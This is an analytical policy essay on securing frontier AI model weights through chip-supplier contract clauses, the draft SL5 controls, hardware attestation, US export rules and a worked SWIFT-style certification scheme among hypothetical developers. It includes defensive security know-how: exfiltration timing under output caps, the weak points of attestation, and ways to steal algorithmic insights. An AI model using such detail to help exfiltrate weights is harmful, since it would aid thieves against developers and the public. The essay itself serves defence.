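Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips that companies buy from an outside supplier. Google and Amazon design their own, and all three rely heavily on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The largest cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though smaller specialists also rent out AI chips. If Nvidia and these three cloud companies all adopted a security clause, it would affect nearly every American frontier developer.

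| Supplier | What it could withhold | Who could avoid the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, such as TSMC | New chips of most advanced designs | Developers with enough chips already, or with Chinese-made ones |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | The developer's next order | Google, which designs its own |
| Cloud company | Rented chips, including those in use | Developers with their own data centres, such as Meta and xAI |

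The manufacturer could block the most chips, but it sells to chip designers and may not know which developer will use the chips. A cloud company knows its customer much better.

A supplier that acted alone could lose business without making anyone safer. Suppose Northgate makes $2 billion a year in profit from Larkspur. If Northgate insists on the clause and Larkspur moves to a more lenient supplier, Northgate loses that profit and Larkspur's weights are no better protected. As with the airlines, the precaution makes sense for one company only if the others take it too. Suppliers that agreed to act together would run the antitrust risks of a joint boycott. A law that applied to all of them would avoid those risks.

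### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to these developers and build AI models of their own. Nvidia has invested in several developers that use its chips.

An investor wants a developer's weights protected because a theft could reduce the value of its stake, but it also loses money if a failed security assessment delays a profitable model. A rival might be too strict. Google, for example, could in principle make Anthropic wait for chips over a minor security gap while excusing a larger one in its own AI team. Google could also learn about Anthropic's systems from a detailed assessment.

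A supplier could avoid much of this by leaving the judgement to someone else. An industry body such as RAND's proposed FASSO could certify developers, and Northgate would only need to check that Larkspur had a certificate. The same test would have to apply to the supplier's own AI team, and a developer that failed would need a way to appeal.

Suppliers would still have to turn away profitable customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, few sales departments would welcome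 a check that could make them lose a customer of that size.

### Three threats to compute

A data centre needs protection even if the developer's own offices are secure. Weights can be stolen there because they must be unencrypted on the chip while it calculates. Someone who controls the computer around the chip, or who can tamper with the chip, may be able to read them. In a rented data centre, those people could include the cloud company's staff. Larkspur and Northgate therefore each need evidence about the other's security, and a scheme that covered only developers would miss some of the buildings where the weights are.

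**Hijacked capacity** is a company's computing power that an intruder uses for their own work. An intruder who used 500 of Larkspur's 50,000 chips would take only 1% of its capacity, which might pass for failed or repeated jobs. But 500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold about 26 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, before allowing for working memory. Larkspur could catch the intruder by comparing the work its chips did with the jobs its staff had authorised.

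**Disguised customers** rent chips under a false identity, through a front company, or across many small accounts. Their payments may be genuine and their chip use may look ordinary, so the cloud company has to find out who owns the business. Protecting Larkspur's weights would not help, because these customers may be training their own models.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

The most detailed proposal for protecting weights inside a data centre is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It builds on SP 800-53, the large catalogue of controls from which NIST also drew its shorter list for defence contractors. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires an organisation to identify certain devices before they connect to its network but lets it choose which ones. The draft fills in that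 blank with the AI chips that handle protected weights, and adds instructions. A company that already uses the catalogue can therefore see exactly what SL5 would add.

The draft has 43 controls in 10 families:

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A cap on outgoing data |
| Supply chain risk | 9 | Inspecting hardware for tampering |
| Acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts |
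| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only approved code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to approve sensitive operations |
| Physical protection | 3 | Double-door entrances that stop people slipping in behind others |
| Personnel security | 3 | Deeper background checks for staff with more access |
| Configuration management | 1 | A list of permitted software |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity |
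| Programme management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |

Later versions will add many more controls. Buildings and hardware come first because a company can't easily change them afterward. A room that blocks stray electromagnetic signals needs shielding built into its structure, and a chip's designers must include its security features before manufacturing starts. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would be impossible if they still had to design the chips.

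A developer at SL5 would keep its most important weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is an isolated network inside a single building, and only approved code can run there. Researchers would do most other work on a larger network that surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world.

Control SC-7(10) gives each enclave RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data. The limit should hold even if nobody notices a theft in progress. The draft sets no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output.

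That condition is easier to meet for a model with few users. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about 4.5 bytes per token. Serving 500 researchers at once would take 0.9 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole connection would need about five months to remove 1.5 terabytes of weights. Serving 100,000 members of the public would take 180 megabits per second, and the thief would need less than 19 hours. The draft is mainly intended for models that a company uses internally to automate its research. Developers would need a different arrangement for models they sell over the internet.

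Control SA-4 has the customer set conditions for the supplier by requiring developers to write security features into their contracts for chips. These features include memory that the surrounding computer can't read, encrypted connections between chips and protection against tampering. One developer might not buy enough chips to change Nvidia's designs, but several asking for the same features would have a better chance.

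Under control SR-5(2), the developer tests a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. This should reveal a feature that fails in every chip, but it is much less likely to reveal tampering with only a few. If an attacker had altered one chip in every 1,000, a random sample of 100 would contain no altered chips about 90% of the time. The draft therefore also calls for protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

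The draft's rules for buildings are adapted from the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. But the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that a building met them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The defence contractors' record suggests that it would not be enough by itself, particularly when failing certification would keep an expensive data centre from opening.

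Suppliers could not yet make SL5 a condition of supply, because nobody could meet it. According to a proposal from IFP, a think tank in Washington, no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model while defending it against the most capable states. IFP recommends that the government build such data centres with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, after testing the technology in small pilots that run models but do not train them. A clause requiring something like SL3 would be more realistic for now.

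### How a chip reports what it is running

The draft also requires AI chips to support hardware attestation. A bank's attestation is a declaration by its staff, whereas in hardware attestation the chip itself produces a signed report of its software. It usually works like this:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a unique secret key inside the chip and records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
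2. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. Any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. The person checking the chip sends it a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
5. The checker verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved versions.

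Larkspur could use this to protect weights in Northgate's data centre. It would send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to chips that passed the check. If the chips also blocked the rest of the computer from accessing their memory, Northgate's staff could run the computer without being able to read the weights.

If an independent assessor had examined the software and published the fingerprint of the approved version, Northgate or a rival developer could also confirm that Larkspur's chips were running that version, without seeing the code or the weights. They could repeat the check every day, whereas an annual assessment can miss controls that lapse a month later, as many did at companies that handle payment cards.

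But the report covers only the chips that take part. If Larkspur had 100,000 chips and presented valid reports from 99,000, the checker would learn nothing about the other 1,000, one of which might hold an unprotected copy of the weights. The supplier's sales records could help by showing how many chips Larkspur had bought. A chip's report also can't show whether an employee has taken a bribe or a building's locks work, so most of the 43 controls would still need human assessors.

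Approved software can also be unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues describe attacks that combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out, which current chips have no mechanism to prevent. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Chip makers generally don't claim that these protections can withstand a physical attack. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports, so hardware attestation is weakest against an attacker who has time alone with the machine.

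### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US law already controls access to computing power through chip suppliers. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover cloud computing services (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

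A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

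A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a frontier model.

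An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading the work across several linked data centres. The rule also covers chips that the operator bought for a permitted purpose but later used for these customers. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

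The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports. BIS also requires chip factories to investigate the designers they work for, so the government has controls at each stage of supply.

Using suppliers as enforcers is attractive mainly because BIS can't easily inspect every data centre in the world but can penalise the companies that supply them. The weakness is that the new licence requirement depends on what a supplier knows, and a customer with something to hide will try to keep the supplier from finding out.

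### Duties to check customers and locate chips

Some customer checks are already compulsory. Johnson reports that the November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and on anyone in a restricted country who indirectly owns or controls them. In June, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised exporters to trace each buyer's ultimate owners. A Singapore company owned by a Chinese group through two holding companies would count as Chinese.

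The government also attaches customer checks to individual licences. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), a company in China that receives certain US chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

These duties apply to particular exports and customers. BIS also proposed requiring all US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*, but BIS does not appear to have adopted that general duty.

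There also appears to be no general duty to make chips report their location, although the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed one. A chip could do this by replying to a signed message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without copying its secret key.

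A location check could reveal that a company had moved chips from Malaysia to China. It would not reveal that a Chinese company was using chips in Malaysia over the internet, which only a customer check could catch.

None of these duties requires a developer to protect its weights, but the government has sometimes tied chip supply to security. A 2024 scheme let approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical security, who could enter the building or log in, how they monitored their systems and how they vetted suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). When the Trump administration authorised chip exports to some Middle Eastern countries, it said licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data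 Center Projects* (2026).

The Biden administration had planned to go further. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set strict security standards for certain companies building data centres abroad and required a licence to export the weights of the largest unpublished models. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the export category for model weights.

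Even a revived version would miss many of the data centres that matter most. An American developer that installs chips in the United States isn't exporting them, so it needs no export licence. Security would become a condition of supply there only if Congress passed a separate law or suppliers put the clause in their contracts.

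## How the cases compare, and a SWIFT-style scheme worked through for model weights

Whether Congress or the chip suppliers make security a condition of getting chips, someone has to write the controls, check that companies follow them and decide who sees the results. The existing schemes divide those jobs differently.

| Scheme | Members | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who sees the result | Worst sanction | Best evidence of effect |
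|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Over 11,500 institutions | SWIFT, unless its overseers object | Member's own auditors or an outside firm | Supervisors, and counterparties the member approves | Report to the supervisor | No fraudulent messages reported from 2021 to the overseers' 2024 report |
| Payment cards | Every business that handles card data | A council formed by five card brands | Outside assessors for large firms; questionnaires and scans for most others | The shop's bank; a public list covers processors | Loss of the right to take cards | Breached firms were 50% less likely to comply than others (2010) |
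| US defence contractors | About 76,000 with sensitive information | Defense Department | Mostly the contractors themselves | Defense Department | Lost contracts and fraud penalties | None measured; auditors found gaps at all nine firms tested |
| Electricity (NERC) | 492 in the western region alone | NERC and utilities, with federal approval | Regional auditors | Regulators; the public gets totals | Fines, originally up to $1 million per violation per day | No US power cut attributed to a cyber incident by 2019 |
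| Nuclear power (INPO) | Every US company with a commercial reactor | INPO | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | All members' chief executives, the regulator and the insurer | Higher premiums; loss of insurance for leaving | Emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per reactor to under one |
| Internet routing (MANRS) | 849 networks in the main programme (2022) | MANRS | MANRS, using public data | Anyone who measures it | Removal and loss of the logo | Valid records for 58% of members' address space, against 30% for others |
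| Web certificates | Every authority the main browsers accept | Browser makers and an industry forum | Yearly auditors, and anyone who searches the logs | Everyone | Removal from browsers | Public logs exposed certificates that Symantec's own investigation had missed |

Outside checks repeatedly found gaps that members had not declared, and controls often lapsed between checks. Sanctions had the most force when they threatened something a member could not do without, but operators hesitated to use them on large members. Browser makers were the main exception, because websites could buy certificates elsewhere. INPO relied on peer pressure, though it also had a regulator's backing. Nobody has isolated how much any of these schemes improved security.

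### Five controls for eight members

Suppose Larkspur and five rival developers each have a model that could do serious harm if someone stole it. They set up a scheme with Northgate and Westbrook, the two cloud providers that house most of their chips. An independent operator, much like the industry body RAND proposed, runs the scheme. Their target is SL3, since nobody can yet meet SL5 and experts disagree much less about SL3 than about the levels above it.

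The five mandatory controls are adapted from the measures that RAND (2024) lists for SL2 and SL3:

| Control | What a developer must do | Evidence the assessor collects |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Keep weights in a few approved places, on machines with no other use | A search of the whole network for stray copies |
| Limited copying | Let at most 20 people make copies, and have several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | Permissions taken directly from the computer systems, and an attempt to make an unapproved copy |
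| Output cap | Limit the data that researchers can take out to 1% of the size of the weights per year, in total | An attempt to send out a large dummy file |
| Permanent logs | Record every use of the weights in a form that nobody can edit | A series of test actions, which should all appear in the log |
| Attack tests | Let skilled outsiders who have seen the system's design and code try to steal the weights | The testers' full report |

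A real SL3 scheme would need many more controls, including office security and staff vetting. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

The output cap applies to all researchers together because an intruder could control many accounts at once. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 accounts can each take out one gigabyte a month. If Larkspur's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, one dishonest researcher would need 125 years to remove them all. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take that tenth in three months, but would need ten years under a total cap of 1% a year.

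Customers' traffic is far too large for that cap. It would have to pass through separate software that returns only the model's answers.

Larkspur's chief executive and head of security sign its attestation before the company finishes training a new model, and again every year. Northgate signs a separate attestation for its own buildings, staff and equipment, because Larkspur can't vouch for them. Between assessments, the chips could produce signed reports showing whether they were still running approved software.

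The operator assigns the assessors and pays them from members' fees, so a developer can't choose a lenient firm. The operator can also make thorough visits because it has only eight members. If it sent 20 people to each member for two weeks every year, twice as often as INPO visits a plant, the visits would take 320 person-weeks, the work of about seven full-time staff.

What each organisation learns depends on what it needs to know and whether the gap is still open:

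| Who | While a gap is open | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, assigned assessor and a designated government agency | Everything | Everything |
| Cloud provider holding the weights | Details of any weakness involving its equipment | Details of the repair to that equipment |
| Other developers | Which control the developer has missed, and the deadline | What went wrong and how the developer fixed it |
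| Customers and the public | Whether the certificate is valid, conditional or suspended | How long the repair took |

A developer that discovers a gap must report it within 72 hours and close it within 30 days. If it misses that deadline, its cloud provider stops delivering chips until it passes a new assessment. After 90 days the operator suspends its certificate. Each cloud provider writes the penalty into its own contracts, which reduces but does not remove the antitrust risk.

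Each developer also pays a $150 million deposit, which it loses if it knowingly makes a false attestation. Even if the operator caught only one false attestation in five, the expected loss of $30 million would outweigh a saving of $20 million. A developer that promptly reports its own mistake keeps the deposit.

### One failed attestation

Larkspur attests that 18 people can copy its weights. Its security team took the number from the list of employees with permission to make copies. The assessor instead works out who could make a copy without permission, and finds far more:

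| How they could copy the weights | People |
|---|---|
| On the approved list | 18 |
| Storage administrators who could give themselves access | 24 |
| Engineers who could change the code that reads the weights | 96 |
| Researchers using a debugging tool that loads all the weights | 61 |
| Total, after removing 15 people counted twice | 184 |

The last group would be easy to overlook. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights. To confirm the problem, the assessor uses an engineer's account to copy a dummy file out of the weight store, and nobody at Larkspur notices for two days.

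The scheme then works as follows:

- **Day 1:** Larkspur stops all copying and switches off the debugging tool.
- **Day 3:** The operator tells the other developers that Larkspur has missed the copying control and has until day 30 to fix it. Northgate gets the details that concern its machines. The public register changes Larkspur's certificate to "conditional".
- **Day 30:** Larkspur has moved the 61 researchers to a system with an output cap, and two people must now approve any change to the code that reads the weights. But too many administrators can still give themselves access, so Northgate holds back its next delivery of chips.
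- **Day 41:** A second assessment finds that 19 people can copy the weights. Larkspur gets its full certificate back, and Northgate delivers the chips.

The other developers then learn what went wrong at Larkspur. One of them, Alder, discovers that its own researchers use the same debugging tool, and it improves its security before the assessor has visited.

Whether Larkspur loses its deposit depends on what it knew. If its security team honestly misunderstood the control, it made a mistake that a clearer definition would prevent. If an engineer had warned the team about the 96 colleagues months earlier, the attestation was probably knowingly false. The operator would need a confidential way for that engineer to report the warning.

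SWIFT's rules would have allowed Larkspur's own audit department to do the assessment. A good internal auditor could have found all 184 people, but a hurried one might have compared the attestation with the approved list, seen 18 names and passed it.

The limit of 20 is open to dispute. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights would never be secure unless developers cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Larkspur's repair partly resolves that disagreement, because most of the 184 people kept doing their jobs through tools that no longer let them copy the weights.

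### Rivals and customers have less at stake than banks

A bank that pays out on a forged instruction can lose its own money. Even so, the banks in SWIFT's ebook had to set up teams, brief their sales staff and chase missing attestations before they could use the information. Larkspur's customers have less reason to make that effort, since the theft of Larkspur's weights may not harm them. Alder might even welcome the news that Larkspur had failed, because Alder could use it to win customers.

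A theft from Larkspur could still hurt Alder. The thief could use Larkspur's model to compete with Alder, and a disaster involving a stolen model could lead to strict new rules for every developer. Reliable evidence that Larkspur is secure also makes Alder's own security spending more worthwhile.

The best reply is to use counterparty visibility for reassurance and leave enforcement to organisations with more power over developers, such as cloud providers and government buyers. The scheme could also make rivals share the losses, as US law does for owners of nuclear reactors. That would give Alder a financial reason to care about Larkspur's controls, although no fund could cover every harm a stolen model might cause.

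### Hiding weaknesses from attackers

A report on Larkspur's 184 employees would be useful to a spy looking for someone to bribe. Even the bare fact that Larkspur had missed the copying control would suggest where to look. SWIFT has a similar problem, which is one reason its members control which counterparties see their attestations.

Tiered disclosure is the best answer. Larkspur has three days to block the most dangerous routes before its rivals hear anything, and they get the details only after the repair. The operator could also leave detailed findings on Larkspur's premises and let authorised officials read them there. Otherwise, an attacker who got into the operator's files would learn the weaknesses of all eight members.

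Publishing totals instead of names would protect secrecy less than it does in electricity. If one of several hundred utilities fails a control, the total barely helps an attacker identify it. With six developers, a total of one failure gives an attacker a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, and people in the industry could probably do better. The scheme therefore can't put pressure on anyone without some loss of secrecy.

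### States can beat a checklist

Banks face attacks from states as well as criminals. US prosecutors blame North Korea for the Bangladesh theft, for example. But the most capable states can put far more effort into stealing a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, gives the size of attack that each security level is meant to withstand. At SL3, a developer should be able to withstand ten professionals spending several months and up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million.

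RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of that kind a year. If one state directed 100 of them at this scheme's six developers, each developer would face about 17. RAND also gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Even at the top price, a $10 million budget would buy four. An assessor can't look for flaws that nobody has reported.

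Larkspur could therefore meet all five controls and still lose its weights to a state. Tests by government hackers would give better evidence, and Mitch and colleagues include them in their proposed government mandate. The testers would try to steal dummy weights by any method they could safely use, and they could find a route that no control covers.

The operator learns more from such a test when the attempt succeeds than when it fails. If Larkspur's defences were so weak that each attempt had an even chance of success, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three attempts all failed. The testers might also hold back their best methods. RAND points out that the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own operations, and using a secret flaw on Larkspur could expose the flaw. A failed attempt should count as evidence of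 security only against the methods the testers used, so the operator would need to know what those were.

### Nobody can recall a stolen model

The Bangladesh thieves got away with less than a tenth of what they requested, because other banks had a chance to stop the payments. A thief can copy Larkspur's weights without going through another institution that could stop the theft. Deadlines that work for banks are therefore too long for a developer. SWIFT gives members up to 18 months to prepare for a new set of controls, and its yearly attestation can leave a new gap undiscovered for months.

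Suppose a gap adds a 1% chance of theft each month. Closing it after one month limits the added risk to 1%, while leaving it open for a year raises it to 11%. This is why Larkspur must stop all copying on the first day, even though this interrupts its research. It is also why developers should attest before they finish training a model, while there are no finished weights to steal.

Detection still has some value once a theft has begun. If an output cap slows the thief, Larkspur may be able to cut the connection before the thief has enough of the model to use. If the whole model has been taken, a prompt warning could give governments and other companies time to prepare for what it can do. For example, if the model is good at hacking, they would urgently need to repair the software flaws it could find.

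### Eight members who know one another

SWIFT can report one bank without much effect on the other 11,500. In a scheme with six developers, each knows that it may need leniency next year. Alder might be lenient with Larkspur in the hope of similar treatment, or join the other large developers in punishing a small one. The operator also has a conflict of interest, because losing one of eight members could cost it an eighth of its income.

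Independent experts should therefore decide individual cases, using penalties that members agreed on before anyone failed. Developers could comment on whether a control was practical but could not vote on whether a rival had met it. The operator could charge several years' fees in advance, and the government agency that sees the findings could challenge a lenient decision.

INPO's members seem to have been more effective critics because they knew one another well, but most were not rivals at first, and a regulator backed them. Without such an authority, six competing developers probably would not discipline one another.

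### Developers outside the scheme

A seventh developer might stay out of the scheme to save money or release its models sooner. If it rents chips from Northgate or Westbrook, their contracts can still require it to meet the controls. If it has its own data centres, only a law or the prospect of losing customers could put much pressure on it.

Foreign developers are harder to bring into the scheme, and some should probably not join. If Chinese and American developers were both members, each would learn which controls the other country's developers had missed. But both governments have reason to want their own developers' models protected from foreign spies and criminals. Each country could run its own scheme using the same published controls, and share certificates but not findings. People outside a country would then have to decide how far to trust its assessors.

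The developer outside the scheme might also build an equally capable model and publish it. If it did so eight months after Larkspur finished its own, protecting Larkspur's weights would have delayed wide access to that capability by eight months at most. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and comparable tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. It argues that in the long run, controlling the models matters less than controlling the other things people need to do harm with them. For a biological weapon, those might include laboratory materials.

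The time could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to improve their defences. The scheme could also focus on models more dangerous than any that developers have published, and relax the controls on older ones as published models catch up. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should meet the controls until the weights are public, because it might discover a danger during testing and decide to keep the model private.

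### What controls on weights leave exposed

Larkspur could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose the knowledge it used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge **algorithmic insights**: the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or more capable. Insights are harder to contain than weights, which sit in a few files that a company can lock away, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

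None of the five controls would stop that. A 500-word description of a new training method takes up about three kilobytes, while Larkspur's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, about 500 million times as much. The description would fit under the output cap, and a researcher could also remember it.

The two kinds of theft also benefit different thieves. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and skilled staff to apply it. But the insight can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. A rival that stole a year's worth of such improvements might therefore need only about a third as many chips to match a given model.

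The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning it from people who have left the company
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside them
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals what it has learned.

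The experts the researchers consulted thought even amateurs could use several methods, such as exploiting former employees or exposed passwords. They worried most about people, such as staff who say too much at a conference.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up sensitive knowledge so that few people have all of it. The study sets out five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. At the second level, teams have an informal practice of sharing sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments, labels on sensitive documents and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments and the company restricts employees' foreign travel. At the fifth, staff cannot work remotely on protected insights and may have to live on site.

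Those restrictions could badly slow research, because research often depends on combining ideas from different teams. The experts broadly agreed on what the first two levels require, but disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest measures outweighed their drawbacks. The study draws on only 20 experts, just one of them in AI research, so it is better evidence about how insights leak than about how much research the defences would prevent.

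A reasonable compromise would make the first two levels mandatory and the third advisory, since SWIFT also keeps controls advisory while its members need time to adopt them. Larkspur would attest to these separately, because a company can protect its weights well and its insights badly. The second level already includes protection for whistleblowers, which the scheme would need anyway because a developer could otherwise use its secrecy rules to silence the engineer who knew about the 96 colleagues.

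The scheme's visits could also spread insights from one developer to another, so the operator could not copy INPO's practice of borrowing staff from other members. It would have to employ its own assessors, show each one only the systems they need to check, and bar them from working for a developer for some time afterwards. These requirements would make it harder to recruit people who understand how frontier developers work, because most would be giving up better-paid jobs.
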